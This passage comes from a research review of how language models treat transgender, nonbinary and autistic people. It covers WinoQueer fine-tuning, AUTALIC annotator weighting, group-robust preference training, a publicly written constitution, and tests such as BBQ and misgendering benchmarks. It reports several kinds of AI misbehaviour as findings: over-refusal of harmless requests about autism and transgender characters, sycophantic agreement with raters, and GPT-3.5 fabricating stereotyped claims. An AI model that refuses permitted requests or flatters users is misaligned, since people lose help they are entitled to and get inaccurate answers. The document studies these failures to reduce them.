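where $u_i$ are the words that the two sentences share and $s_{<u_i}$ is everything before each of them. A model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the sentence about LGBTQ+ people scores higher, so 50 is neutral. The identity word itself doesn't count, which stops the rarity of "cisgender" from deciding the result directly. But a model that has seldom seen the word may still struggle to predict what follows it.

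Across 20 models, the average score was 66.5 overall, 65.4 for transgender people and 70.8 for nonbinary people. Scores varied widely between models. On the transgender pairs, one version of BERT scored 92, the similar model RoBERTa scored 49 and a medium-sized GPT-2 scored 27. As with the German version, unfamiliar words probably explain part of this spread. All 20 models are small and were superseded long ago.

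### Text about queer people and text by them

Felkner and colleagues then trained 16 of the models further on either US news articles on LGBTQ+ topics or tweets. Each collection had about 4.1 million sentences from 2015 to 2022. The team had predicted in a 2022 pilot study, *Towards WinoQueer*, that queer people's own writing would work better than mainstream news.

| Model | Before | After news | After tweets |
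|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base (uncased) | 74.5 | 45.7 | 41.1 |
| RoBERTa large | 71.1 | 57.2 | 58.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 66.2 | 65.3 | 36.7 |
| BLOOM-560m | 65.1 | 73.9 | 42.5 |
| Average of all 16 | 66.5 | 57.2 | 49.5 |
| Average distance from 50 | 16.5 | 9.2 | 7.5 |

The average fell by 9.3 points with news and 17.0 with tweets. (The paper gives 10.3 and 18.0 because it miscalculates the changes for one model.) With tweets, the average ended up almost exactly neutral, but only because eight models scored below 50 and eight above. GPT-2 XL overcorrected, favoring the insult about straight or cisgender people in 63% of pairs. In the last row of the table, calculated from the paper's scores for each model, deviations from 50 in either direction count as bias. On that measure, both collections helped a good deal, and tweets were only slightly better than news.

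The comparison also probably doesn't isolate the effect of authorship. The researchers describe the tweets as written by queer people, but they collected them by searching for hashtags such as #transrightsarehumanrights and the numbers of bills restricting transgender people's rights, and they describe no check on who wrote them. Many of the writers were presumably allies. People who opposed the bills were also more likely to use the hashtags, while a news article about the same bill would usually quote its supporters too. The tweets were therefore friendlier to transgender people than the news articles, as well as more informal. A fairer test would compare essays by transgender writers with equally sympathetic essays about transgender people by other writers, and would include a model trained on tweets about an unrelated subject, such as gardening.

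The gains for nonbinary people were smaller than those for LGBTQ+ people in general, and were larger with the news articles than with the tweets. The scores don't measure whether the models then wrote better stories or became worse at other tasks. But the experiment does show that a moderate amount of added text can greatly change which insulting sentences a model scores as likely.

*Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* also uses the survey method. In German-speaking settings, 103 people reported 430 experiences of bias, which the researchers turned into 387 sentence pairs. One of the biases people reported most often was the claim that being queer is a phase or a trend.

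Reading hundreds of such answers is slow and distressing, especially for researchers from the same community. *GPT is Not an Annotator* (Felkner, Thompson and May, 2024) therefore tested whether GPT-3.5 could extract the claims from the original survey. GPT-3.5 got 38% right and another 22% right except for grammar, but 31% of its claims, and 48% of those about nonbinary people, were not in the answers. It typically invented claims that LGBTQ+ people "are confused" or promiscuous. It also turned some lesbians' reports of being catcalled into the claim that lesbians catcall others. When the researchers rebuilt the test from GPT-3.5's claims, models' scores on the new version explained only 14% of the variation in their scores on the original.

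Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The result still matters for anyone who plans to have a model write the missing examples of transgender or autistic people. A model that lacks information may fill in a stereotype, and a model trained on those examples will learn the stereotype.

### Rewriting existing text

Developers can also make new examples by editing old ones. A program takes a sentence such as "Maria finished her shift", swaps in other names and pronouns, and adds "Casey finished xir shift" to the training data. The data then includes people with different pronouns doing the same ordinary things, which adding news about legislation would not achieve. The program has to recognize that "her" becomes "xir" in this sentence but "xem" in "I called her". It should also skip biographies of real people, because changing their pronouns would train the model to misgender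 them.

The measured gains come from the 2023 tokenizer experiment described earlier. Training a small model on rewritten biographies made it more accurate on "xe", and separate vocabulary entries for the pronoun's forms helped further, though the model was still wrong more often than right. Each new entry starts without any learned meaning, so the developer has to train it, and someone has to decide which neopronouns get one. The best models in the 2025 gap-filling test already handled neopronouns well, so these changes may be unnecessary for the largest models but may still help small ones that run on a phone.

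Pronouns suit this method because changing them seldom makes a sentence false. Identity words are harder to swap. Replacing "cisgender" with "transgender" throughout a medical article will produce wrong advice about cancer screening, and swapping "autistic" and "neurotypical" in an essay about sensory overload produces nonsense. The method works best for text in which the identity doesn't matter, such as a story about a nurse who misses a bus.

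### Curated pictures and neurodivergent people

For image generators, the evidence on curated data is limited to opinion. In a 2023 survey by Ungless and colleagues, the favorite proposal was training on more pictures of non-cisgender people, but the researchers did not train such a model. A fairly simple test would be to train an open image model further on a few thousand everyday photographs with "transgender" in the captions, then compare how many flags and bare torsos appear in images generated before and after the training. Researchers would also need to check prompts that just mention "a woman", since a model can lose some of what it learned about one group when it is trained on another.

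None of the text experiments in this section reports a separate result for autistic people or people with ADHD or dyslexia. ToxiGen's prompts cover mental disability, but those results appear only in the pooled score. The method of Felkner and colleagues would be easy to apply to autism. One copy of a model could learn from essays by autistic adults and another from essays about autism by parents and clinicians, matched for length and topic. Researchers could then ask both copies whether a tired autistic user should skip after-work drinks. The test should also include autistic users who say they love parties, because the first copy would have a new bias if it gave everyone the advice that suits the people who wrote its essays.

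Developers could also use AUTALIC, Rizvi's dataset of Reddit sentences, to train a filter that distinguishes ableist remarks from autistic people's own discussions. Its use for commercial models is uncertain because it comes with rules on access, commercial use and privacy, and a procedure for requesting approval.

### Consent and the risk of outing people

*WinoQueer* used two very different standards of consent. Survey respondents read a form that warned them about upsetting content and explained that short excerpts would become public while full answers stayed confidential. They could skip any question. For the tweets, the researchers followed Twitter's terms of service and removed identifying details, but they don't describe asking the people who wrote them. That is common practice with millions of posts, but someone who used a hashtag for a protest in 2016 did not agree to help train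 a language model. Rizvi, who is neurodivergent and whose writing is widely available online, objects to models that reuse people's words "without our knowledge or consent".

Transgender people whose writing is used as training data risk being outed as well as going unpaid. Someone who was open about their transition at 19 may tell nobody about it at 30. Removing the name from a post doesn't hide its author if a search for the exact wording still finds the original, and language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. A collection of posts by transgender people is also a list of people who are probably transgender, which could be dangerous if it leaked or if a hostile government demanded it. Autistic people who hide their diagnosis from an employer face a similar problem.

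To show that text by a community works better than text about it, researchers need to know who wrote what, but those records could expose the writers. One compromise is for community organizations to collect writing from volunteers, check who wrote it and pass on only the text. Contributors could be paid and could withdraw before training starts, though removing a text's influence from a finished model is much harder. Volunteers would also be unrepresentative, because people with the most to fear from exposure would stay away. A model trained on the volunteers' writing might learn mainly from confident, well-connected activists.

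### Whether a small collection can outweigh pretraining

The tweets contain perhaps 60 million words, equal to about 2% of the text used to pretrain BERT. Current models are pretrained on trillions of words, and the same tweets would make up around a thousandth of a percent of that. Mixed in at random, they would probably have little effect on how a model handles common words such as "woman", but they might affect how it handles "xem", which hardly appears elsewhere.

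Even a small dataset can have a large effect if a model sees it late in training, because later text has more influence on the model's final behavior. *WinoQueer*'s extra training came after pretraining and moved some models well past neutral. Ovalle and colleagues compared training stages and found that four base models with very different levels of bias ended up with similar levels after training on the same later data. Parameter-efficient training, which adjusts only a small part of a model, is also reducing the computation needed for such late changes. *PRIDE* (2025) applies this method to identity discrimination.

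A correction made late in training may not last, however. Li and colleagues cite studies in which preference training taught a model to avoid toxic text without removing its ability to produce it, and in which further fine-tuning on harmless material weakened a model's safety training. Felkner and colleagues tested their models immediately after training them on the tweets, whereas a commercial developer would go on to train the model as an assistant, with data that could undo the change. An experiment could use three copies of a model, adding the same community writing during pretraining in the first, just after pretraining in the second, and to the example answers in the third. All three would then go through the same preference training before researchers tested what they write about transgender or autistic people.

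## Changing the feedback, the written principles and the instructions

Two models with the same pretraining data can turn out differently depending on who judges their answers and how the developer combines those judgments. Instructions given to a model in use can also change its answers, and they cost far less than training.

### How a majority vote removes a minority's judgment

Suppose nine annotators, two of them autistic, check a chatbot's sentences for ableism. One sentence praises a man for keeping a job "despite" his autism. Both autistic annotators and one other object, and the other six see nothing wrong. The majority label is "not ableist", and a model trained on that label learns the same thing as if all nine had agreed.

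When two of nine annotators are autistic and both find a sentence demeaning, at least three of the other seven must also object to make a majority. If each of those seven has a 20% chance of objecting, this happens only about 15% of the time, so a majority vote overrules the autistic annotators on about 85% of such sentences. Recording the share of annotators who object, such as three out of nine, would at least show that people disagreed.

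Real labels show a similar loss. For *AUTALIC*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2024) collected 2,400 sentences about autism from 192 Reddit forums, along with the surrounding sentences. Nine student volunteers, at least three of them neurodivergent, attended an orientation on prejudice against autistic people. Three of the nine then labelled each sentence as ableist, not ableist or in need of more context. Majority vote labelled 242 sentences (10%) as ableist.

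The volunteers chose "ableist" 1,023 times. The 242 sentences that the majority labelled ableist had two or three of these votes each, at most 726 in total. So at least 297 other sentences had a single vote for "ableist", and the dataset's majority labels count them as not ableist. Some of those votes were probably mistakes. Agreement between annotators, corrected for chance, was only 0.25 out of 1. Many disputed sentences used medical language or stereotypes, which an autistic person asking for advice may use as readily as someone hostile. The dataset includes every individual label, so other researchers don't have to use the majority labels.

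Disagreement among raters may matter less in preference training, where they compare whole answers. In the story study by Smith and colleagues, participants often disagreed about individual sentences, but in five of the seven groups most agreed that the story as a whole contained ableism.

### Giving some annotators more weight

Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2026), in *Annotator Positionality as Signal*, recounted AUTALIC's votes with more weight for annotators who had more autistic traits and more accepting attitudes. Each annotator took the Autism Quotient, a questionnaire about attitudes (for example, whether autistic people should have children) and an Implicit Association Test. The researchers scaled the three results from 0 to 1, with 1 for the least implicit bias, and averaged them into a trust score $R_i$. An annotator's weight $W_i$ is that score divided by the average for their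 team of three, and the weighted label is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i W_i \, y_i}{\sum_i W_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if annotator $i$ called the sentence ableist and 0 if not. A sentence counts as ableist if $\hat{y}$ is above 0.5.

Eight language models, none with more than 20 billion parameters, then classified the sentences using seven prompts. Their average agreement with the weighted labels was 0.118, which was 0.012 lower than with the majority labels. Rizvi and colleagues conclude that majority voting underrepresents autistic people and those who accept them.

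The weights are too similar to support that conclusion. They range from 0.881 to 1.168, and the three weights in a team add up to 3. One annotator would need a weight above 1.5 to outvote the other two, so the scheme can't reverse any two-to-one vote. The small drop in agreement probably has another cause, such as the treatment of "needs more context" votes. Lower agreement with language models is also weak evidence of whose views the labels represent.

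The choice of test also mattered. Weighting by autistic traits alone made no significant difference, while weighting by stated attitudes alone slightly raised the models' agreement with the labels, because the most accepting annotators called fewer sentences ableist. Agreement among the three annotators with high autism scores was only 0.208, so they didn't share a single view that a better way of combining their labels could recover.

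A more basic objection to wider weights is that weighting by attitude assumes the conclusion. If people who reject a certain view of autism count for more, that view is likely to be labeled ableist more often. Those labels then can't serve as independent evidence that ordinary voters overlook ableism. A developer who thought chatbots were too sensitive could use the same method to give more weight to people who agreed.

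However, there is a reasonable defense of unequal weights. In *Subjective Isms?*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) accept that treating every annotator's view as valid can suit subjective tasks such as judging sentiment, but they warn against confusing hate with offence. Offence depends on the reader, but whether a sentence describes autistic people as less than human depends much more on what the sentence says, and someone who agrees with that description may be a poor judge of it.

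Knowledge is a safer basis for weighting than attitude. An annotator who knows what Autism Speaks is will understand some sentences better, whatever they think of the organization. Developers could test for such knowledge and check the resulting labels against the judgments of autistic people who had no part in the project. They can also exclude careless annotators without measuring anyone's prejudice. One annotator in the 2026 study gave 99.3% of sentences a label other than "not ableist", compared with 28–44% for the others. (Those rates imply far more such labels than AUTALIC's published totals contain, so at least one set of figures must be wrong or come from different data.)

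Other researchers try to learn more from each annotator. Rizvi, Morales-Flores and colleagues compared labelling methods with six participants, and argue that majority voting misses nuances in anti-autistic language. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, in *Label from Somewhere*, invite crowd workers to reflect on how their social position affects their labels. These reflections could help a developer distinguish an objection based on experience from a mistake, but collecting them takes time, and preference training can use a hundred thousand comparisons.

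*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) studies the effects on a model more directly. The researchers used DPO to train models on feedback from different demographic groups, and tried different ways of resolving disagreements in the labels. They found substantial disagreement within groups, so even labels from one group don't represent a single shared opinion.

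### Language models as substitute judges

Recruiting transgender or autistic raters is slow, but *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives a strong reason not to replace them with a language model asked to judge as if it were one of them. The study compared 23 open-weight models with real annotators on three subjective tasks. Without demographic information, the models best reproduced the judgments of White, college-educated people. Adding an annotator's gender, age, race or education moved the models' judgments toward those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. The harm was greatest for judgments of offensiveness, where profiles that combined several traits made it worse.

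Those profiles didn't cover disability, but the 2026 AUTALIC study tested prompts that told models "You are an autistic person". The models' answers agreed less with the weighted labels under these prompts than under instructions to treat autism as a valid difference. The comparison is imperfect because the autistic-persona prompts left out those instructions. Still, it doesn't support replacing autistic raters with a model given an autistic persona, and models have also produced odd results when rewriting text in an autistic voice.

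### Protecting the worst-served group

Even with the right raters, a small group can have little influence, because ordinary DPO reduces the average loss over all preference pairs. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, propose reducing the loss of whichever group the model serves worst:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{g} \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g)$$

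Here $\pi$ is the model, $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the set of preference pairs from group $g$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ is the DPO loss, averaged over that group.

Suppose 900 pairs come from cisgender raters and have an average loss of 0.30, while 100 come from transgender raters and have an average loss of 0.90. The overall average is 0.36. If a change to the model lowers the first loss to 0.28 and raises the second to 1.00, the overall average falls to 0.352. The change is therefore an improvement under ordinary DPO, but it is worse under the group-robust method because the worst group's loss has risen. During training, the group-robust algorithm gives each group a weight that increases as the group's losses accumulate, and groups with high weights influence the model more.

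Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on Gemma-2B, a small language model, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. They didn't test it on transgender or neurodivergent people. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) presents another method meant to stop training from suppressing minority preferences. For each set of preferences, it uses that set's rewards to calculate how much better or worse an answer is.

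Some evidence suggests that nonbinary people could benefit from these changes. *DiverValue-Bench* (2025) measured how well models matched the values of users in Western countries. Most models scored similarly for women and men, but most scored lower for nonbinary or third-gender users, at 46–66%. Claude scored about 79% for this group. The sample was small, and the paper warns against drawing conclusions about whole populations from it.

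Group-robust training would also create problems for these groups. Developers would need to know which raters are transgender or autistic, and such records could out people. The method adds the group's name to the prompt, so the trained model may need a user's group in the prompt to apply what it learned. A user who disclosed that they were autistic might then get whatever the average autistic rater preferred, which is close to stereotyping them.

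If raters within a group disagree, as autistic raters might, the group's loss stays high whatever the model does, and the algorithm keeps giving the group more weight without being able to satisfy it. The developer also has to decide which groups count. People who object to using stated pronouns could be the worst-served group in some datasets, and the formula would then protect them too. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst-served group can reduce average performance, and offer a version that balances the two.

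### Principles chosen by the public

In Constitutional AI, a training method developed at Anthropic, a model judges answers against a written list of principles called a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the hidden choices of raters. The developer usually writes the list, but in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had members of the public write one.

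They recruited 1,002 US adults who had some familiarity with generative AI and were representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. After removing duplicates and unusable entries, the team had 275 statements. Software sorted the participants into two clusters according to how they voted, and the team scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the probabilities that a member of each cluster $g$ would agree with it:

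$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Statements needed a score of at least about 0.72. The multiplication keeps the larger cluster from simply outvoting the smaller one.

It doesn't protect a small identity group whose members are spread across both clusters. If about ten participants were transgender, a rule that 90% of each cluster supported would score 0.81 and pass even if all ten rejected it. A rule to protect transgender people that 95% of one cluster and 60% of the other supported would score 0.57 and fail. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule.

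This vote was more favorable to disabled people than that example might suggest. One of the public's principles favors answers that are "adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities", while the Anthropic constitution used for comparison did not focus specifically on accessibility. The public's rule against racism and sexism also covers discrimination based on "sexual preference" but doesn't mention gender identity.

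Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model fills in missing information with stereotypes. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, perhaps because of the accessibility principle. The two models performed about equally well in mathematics and language, and raters found them about equally helpful.

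The improvement is encouraging, but its cause is unclear. Bias fell on every dimension, so the public's many principles about objectivity may have mattered more than the one about accessibility for disabled people. Training a third model without the accessibility principle would help to separate their effects. The disability score combines different disabilities, so it can't show whether answers about autistic people improved. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed its principles, and according to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a particular principle.

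### What developers' own principles cover

Developers' published principles mostly treat identity in general terms. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution includes equal and fair treatment and the safety of vulnerable groups among the values Claude should weigh. It also calls for neutral wording on contested topics. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibit hateful content aimed at protected groups and warn against sycophancy. Anthropic's published system instructions for its late-2025 models tell them to be cautious about humor and creative writing based on stereotypes, including stereotypes of majority groups.

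These rules clearly cover an insulting joke about transgender women. They give less guidance when a tired user writes "I am autistic" and asks whether to go out. A model trying to avoid stereotyping could either ignore the disclosure or respond to needs that many autistic people report. *C3AI* describes earlier research in which a few general principles made models relatively harmless and specific ones gave finer control. A specific principle for such cases might be to use a disclosure only where it is relevant and to give more weight to what users say about themselves.

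### Examples, explanations and user settings

Changing a prompt takes minutes and doesn't require access to the model's weights. It works best when the task is clear and the model already has most of the ability it needs. In the 2025 pronoun test, for instance, adding examples to the prompt doubled DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on "xe".

Recognizing ableism is harder. This table shows the average agreement between the eight models in the 2026 study and the weighted labels.

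| Prompt | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Instructions to treat autism as a valid difference | 0.155 |
| Step-by-step questions about speaker, wording and harm | 0.161 |
| 283 examples from annotators with high autism scores | 0.103 |
| 283 examples from annotators with low autism scores | 0.099 |
| "You are an autistic person" or similar (three versions) | 0.094–0.109 |

The prompts with examples did worse than those without, but they also left out the instructions about how to view autism. Their length may have been a problem too. StarlingLM, whose performance dropped the most, can process only 8,192 word fragments at once, and 283 examples could fill most of that. But Llama Guard 3 also did worse despite its much larger limit, so length can't be the whole explanation. In the original AUTALIC tests, examples helped some of the four models and slightly hurt others.

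Asking for reasoning changed the models' mistakes more than it reduced them. In a sample of 92 explanations, none of those from the step-by-step prompt avoided answering the question, compared with 25% of those from the basic instructions. But only 13% considered who was speaking, although the prompt had asked for that. One model recognized "aspie" as a word that autistic people have reclaimed but still labelled the sentence ableist. In the clinic appointments, explanations also reduced some biases but increased another.

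Retraining did better on the same kind of task. Rizvi and colleagues trained BERT, a small older model, on four-fifths of AUTALIC and tested it on the rest. Its F1 score, which combines the share of ableist sentences a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct, rose from 0.43 to 0.90. The best score from prompting a larger model was 0.59. The size of the gain is uncertain because the test set contained only about 50 ableist sentences. The paper also reports that the retrained model still had many false positives, and BERT may have learned these nine annotators' labeling habits. A prompt can't teach a model nearly as much about a community's language as retraining can, and it affects only the conversations or products that include it.

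Users can write their own instructions, and many chatbots can save them. An autistic user might ask for numbered steps but add that the chatbot shouldn't assume they want to avoid people. Such an instruction would suit several of the people Wohn and colleagues interviewed. Developers could offer the same control as a setting that lets users choose whether the chatbot uses a disclosure, such as being autistic, for style only, for the substance of advice as well, or only when they ask.

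Wohn and colleagues tested disclosures but not settings of this kind. Researchers could rerun their scenarios with a style-only setting and check that the layout changes but the advice about going out stays the same. The model's default behavior matters more than an optional setting, because even a setting that works would help only people who know that disclosure affects the advice. It would also leave a stored record of a diagnosis or gender identity, which some users have good reason to avoid.

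### Over-refusal and flattery

In the 2026 study by Rizvi and colleagues, the models found 53% of the ableist sentences on average, but only 17% of the sentences they flagged were ableist. If a developer used one of these models to score a chatbot's answers, it would mostly penalize harmless text about autism, and the chatbot could learn to avoid the subject. In the earlier AUTALIC tests, Llama 3 flagged 42 sentences that every human annotator had accepted, and 29 of them came from discussions within the autistic community.

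The model trained on the public constitution appeared to decline political opinion questions more often than the comparison model, but it explained why the moon landing was real when the comparison model refused to answer. On transgender topics, the same principles might produce fuller answers about medical evidence but more refusals to answer questions about sports. T3 respondents liked refusal less than any other option.

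Training against bias doesn't have to increase refusals. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B responded to 94.8% of questions about disability before such training and 99.5% afterward, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B responded to all of them both times. The paper is mainly about bias spillover, in which training aimed at one kind of bias affects another. A developer who trains a model to treat transgender people better should therefore check its answers about autistic people too.

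Raters often prefer answers that agree with them, so giving more weight to raters from one group, such as transgender people, could teach a model to agree with anyone who says they belong to it. That is fine for pronouns but dangerous for medical claims. A saved instruction to "believe what I say about myself" is also risky because a model could apply it to both. A useful test would have a user state that their pronouns are xe/xem and that doubling a prescribed hormone dose is safe. The model should use the pronouns and challenge the claim about the dose.

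## Evaluating models separately for each group

A developer who has changed a model's data, raters or instructions needs to know whether the model now treats transgender and neurodivergent people better. A single score for all users won't show that, because small groups hardly affect it.

Disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting results separately for each group, can reveal problems that don't show up in a model's overall error rate. Suppose a tester sends a model 10,000 prompts, and it makes errors on 2% of the 9,900 about cisgender people and 30% of the 100 about transgender people. That is 198 errors plus 30, or 2.28% overall. An update then cuts the error rate for cisgender people to 1.7% and doubles the rate for transgender people to 60%. The overall rate is still 2.28%, so a developer who watches only that figure will miss both changes.

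### How many prompts a small group needs

Each group's result is also less certain than the overall result, because it comes from fewer prompts. The last column of this table gives the 95% interval, roughly the range of true error rates that fit the result.

| Prompts | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 about cisgender people | 198 | 2% | 1.7–2.3% |
| 100 about transgender people | 30 | 30% | 22–40% |
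| 10 about people who are both transgender and autistic | 3 | 30% | 11–60% |

A hundred prompts are enough to show that this model has a serious problem, though not exactly how serious. With only ten prompts, even a perfect result would be weak evidence that a model is reliable, since a model that fails a quarter of the time would still get all ten right in about 6% of such tests.

Testers invent most of these prompts, so they can write 1,000 for the smallest group and narrow its interval to about 27–33%. The prompts have to differ in substance, because 1,000 copies of one sentence with different names would mostly measure how the model responds to that sentence.

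Parks's claim that bias against transgender people and bias against autistic people amplify each other is harder to test. A tester has to measure how much higher the error rate is for autistic transgender users than for non-autistic transgender users, then subtract the same gap among cisgender users. With 100 prompts for each of the four groups and error rates near 30%, the margin of error on that difference is about 18 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts each, it is about 6 points.

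Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a model treats 40 groups identically, a tester who uses the usual 5% threshold will still find about two statistically significant gaps by chance. The tester can check these gaps by repeating the test for those groups with new prompts.

### Which bias tests developers report

Ovalle and colleagues, who compared training stages, also surveyed the public documentation for 15 leading model families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen 2. The most common bias test was red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad answers. Developers conducted and reported it in very different ways, and some reported no bias test at all.

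Five public benchmarks in the survey compare how models treat different groups, and all five cover men and women. Three (Winogender, WinoBias and BOLD) cover no other gender. Discrim-Eval adds "non-binary", and BBQ adds transgender men and women, although Ovalle and colleagues point out that the original BBQ paper doesn't mention this.

Only five of the 15 families had results on any of these benchmarks, and three of the five were generations of Claude. All five had results on BBQ. It was therefore more common for a developer to report no benchmark of this kind than to report only ones that left out transgender people.

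Ovalle and colleagues warn against filling such gaps by just adding more groups to existing tests. A question about whether a girl or a boy is bad at math draws on a stereotype about girls. If a tester replaced "girl" with "autistic student", the scoring would be backwards, because the stereotype is that autistic people are good at math.

The models in that survey are now old, but BBQ is still in use. Anthropic included it in its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 and in its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both reports also cover political even-handedness. Anthropic was one of the few companies in the survey that reported BBQ, so its practice is a poor guide to what other developers do.

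Summaries of these results tend to be broad. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes results on its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity as "broadly comparable" to those of Claude Opus 5. Overall results could be comparable even if answers improved for most people and got worse for transgender people. To check for this, readers need each group's score and the number of questions it is based on.

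### How BBQ works

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses short scenes based on documented stereotypes. In one, two people arrive at a lawyer's office, one carrying a stack of papers and the other in a wheelchair. The model must answer who was unable to understand the discussion by choosing either person or "unknown". Nothing in the scene answers the question, so "unknown" is correct. A model that picks the person in the wheelchair is relying on a stereotype that physically disabled people are less intelligent.

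A second version adds that the man in the wheelchair laid out his legal case while the man with the papers struggled with the technical terms. The man with the papers is now the right answer, so this version tests whether the model follows the stereotype over the text. Each version also comes with the opposite question, about who understood the discussion well. Asking both questions separates a model that relies on the stereotype from one that tends to name the man in the wheelchair whatever the question.

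For scenes with too little information, the bias score is

$$s = (1 - \text{accuracy})\left(2 \cdot \frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{named}}} - 1\right)$$

where $n_{\text{named}}$ is the number of answers that name one of the two people, and $n_{\text{biased}}$ is the number of those that fit the stereotype. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 90 of 100 questions and names someone in the other ten, eight times in line with the stereotype. The part in brackets is 0.6, and multiplying it by the error rate of 0.10 gives 0.06, or 6%. A score of 0 means no consistent bias, and 100% means that every answer followed the stereotype.

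None of the 2021 models answered more than 67.5% of the unclear questions correctly, and up to 77% of their errors matched the stereotype. Newer models do much better. GPT-4 answered 98% of them correctly in Bai and colleagues' study of word associations. At that accuracy, the bias score can't exceed 2%, even if every remaining error reflects a stereotype about the same group.

Answering "unknown" when the text gives no answer is useful because it keeps a model from guessing unfairly. But a good BBQ score doesn't rule out the kind of bias that Bai's indirect test found. BBQ also doesn't test whether a model uses the right pronouns, refuses harmless requests about transgender people, or tells a tired autistic user to stay home. Most requests to a chatbot don't offer "unknown" as an option. BBQ has also been on the web since 2021, so newer models may have seen its questions in training.

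The category scores are averages too. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024), BBQ has 5,672 questions on gender identity and 1,556 on disability. The gender identity score combines stereotypes about girls and math with any about transgender people, and the disability score combines any stereotypes about autistic people with those about people with other disabilities. Separate scores can matter even when two names refer to much the same group, since one 2021 model's bias differed between "Black" and "African American".

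BBQ includes some questions about people who belong to two groups, but these combine race with gender or with income, never gender identity with disability. The results were too inconsistent for Parrish and colleagues to conclude that the models responded to the combination. They also warn that a bias score near zero doesn't prove a model unbiased, because each category uses a small set of scenes (25 in most cases), all reflecting American culture.

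### When two tests of misgendering disagree

Misgendering seems easier to measure than stereotyping, but different tests can give different results for the same model. Some tests measure which pronoun a model gives the highest probability in a blank, while others check the text it writes freely for misgendering. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, examined whether the two kinds of test give matching results.

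The researchers used the gap-filling items by Hossain and colleagues, the TANGO prompts, and a third dataset, RUFF, which describes people by occupation instead of name. They converted each dataset so that they could test models on it both by gap-filling and by free continuation. For a gap-filling item, they cut the text just before the gap and had the model continue it. For a TANGO prompt, they took a continuation the model had written, replaced its pronoun with a gap and had the model score the alternatives. They tested six open models, all versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral that have since been superseded.

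The two methods disagreed about whether misgendering had occurred on 20.2% of items overall and on 24.2% of those with "xe". Agreement of about 80% is weaker than it sounds, because two unrelated tests that each pass a model on 90% of items would agree on 82% of them by chance.

Correlations take this into account. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, the two versions of Hossain's items had correlations close to 0 for nearly every model and pronoun, partly because the results were so lopsided. One Mixtral model, for example, got every "xe" item right in the gap-filling version, which leaves no variation to correlate. For TANGO, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.76. Some of that agreement results from the test's design, because the gap came from the model's own sentence and a model will often pick the pronoun it has just written.

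Claude 4 Sonnet scored 100% on "xe" in a gap-filling test in 2025, but that result doesn't show how often it would misgender someone in a reference letter. Subramonian and colleagues recommend choosing a test that matches how the model will be used. A chatbot needs to be tested in conversations, while a system that ranks ready-made sentences can reasonably be tested using probabilities.

Two of the researchers also read 2,400 continuations. They agreed with each other on pronouns in 96% of a shared sample, but the automatic check often had a lower rate of agreement with them. It missed mistakes after the first pronoun and couldn't tell when a pronoun referred to somebody else.

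The readers also found behavior that a pronoun count would miss. Llama 3.1 70B often avoided pronouns for people who use "xe", repeating the name or job instead, though it used other people's pronouns correctly. Some models stated that "Elizabeth is a girl" after being told that Elizabeth's pronouns were he/him/his. The researchers acknowledge that whether this is misgendering depends on how Elizabeth identifies. Some models also gave everyone in a story the same pronouns, for example using "xe" for both a programmer and the programmer's boss.

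These errors make it harder to compare groups. If a test is less reliable for "xe" than for "he", part of the measured gap between them may come from the test rather than the model. Testers can check for this by having people read a sample of answers for each pronoun. A random sample of all the answers would contain mostly "he" and "she", so it could miss the test's errors on "xe".

### Trying out the T3 list of harms

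A wider test would cover what a model writes about transgender people as well as which pronouns it uses. Ungless and colleagues began this work by writing automatic checks for seven of the harms in T3, the list they compiled with transgender and nonbinary people. They put each of 27 identity phrases into 36 creative writing requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations, which made 972 prompts. One request, unrelated to gender, was for a story about someone who wears dental braces for 20 years.

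The models were GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and OLMo 2, none of them current. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged all the answers, including its own. The table lists the models that showed each behavior significantly more often for transgender or nonbinary characters than for cisgender ones.

| Behavior | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Dwelling on negative experiences of gender | GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, OLMo 2 |
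| Presenting a character as an inspiration because of their identity | GPT-3.5, OLMo 2 |
| Refusing the request | GPT-3.5, for transgender characters only |

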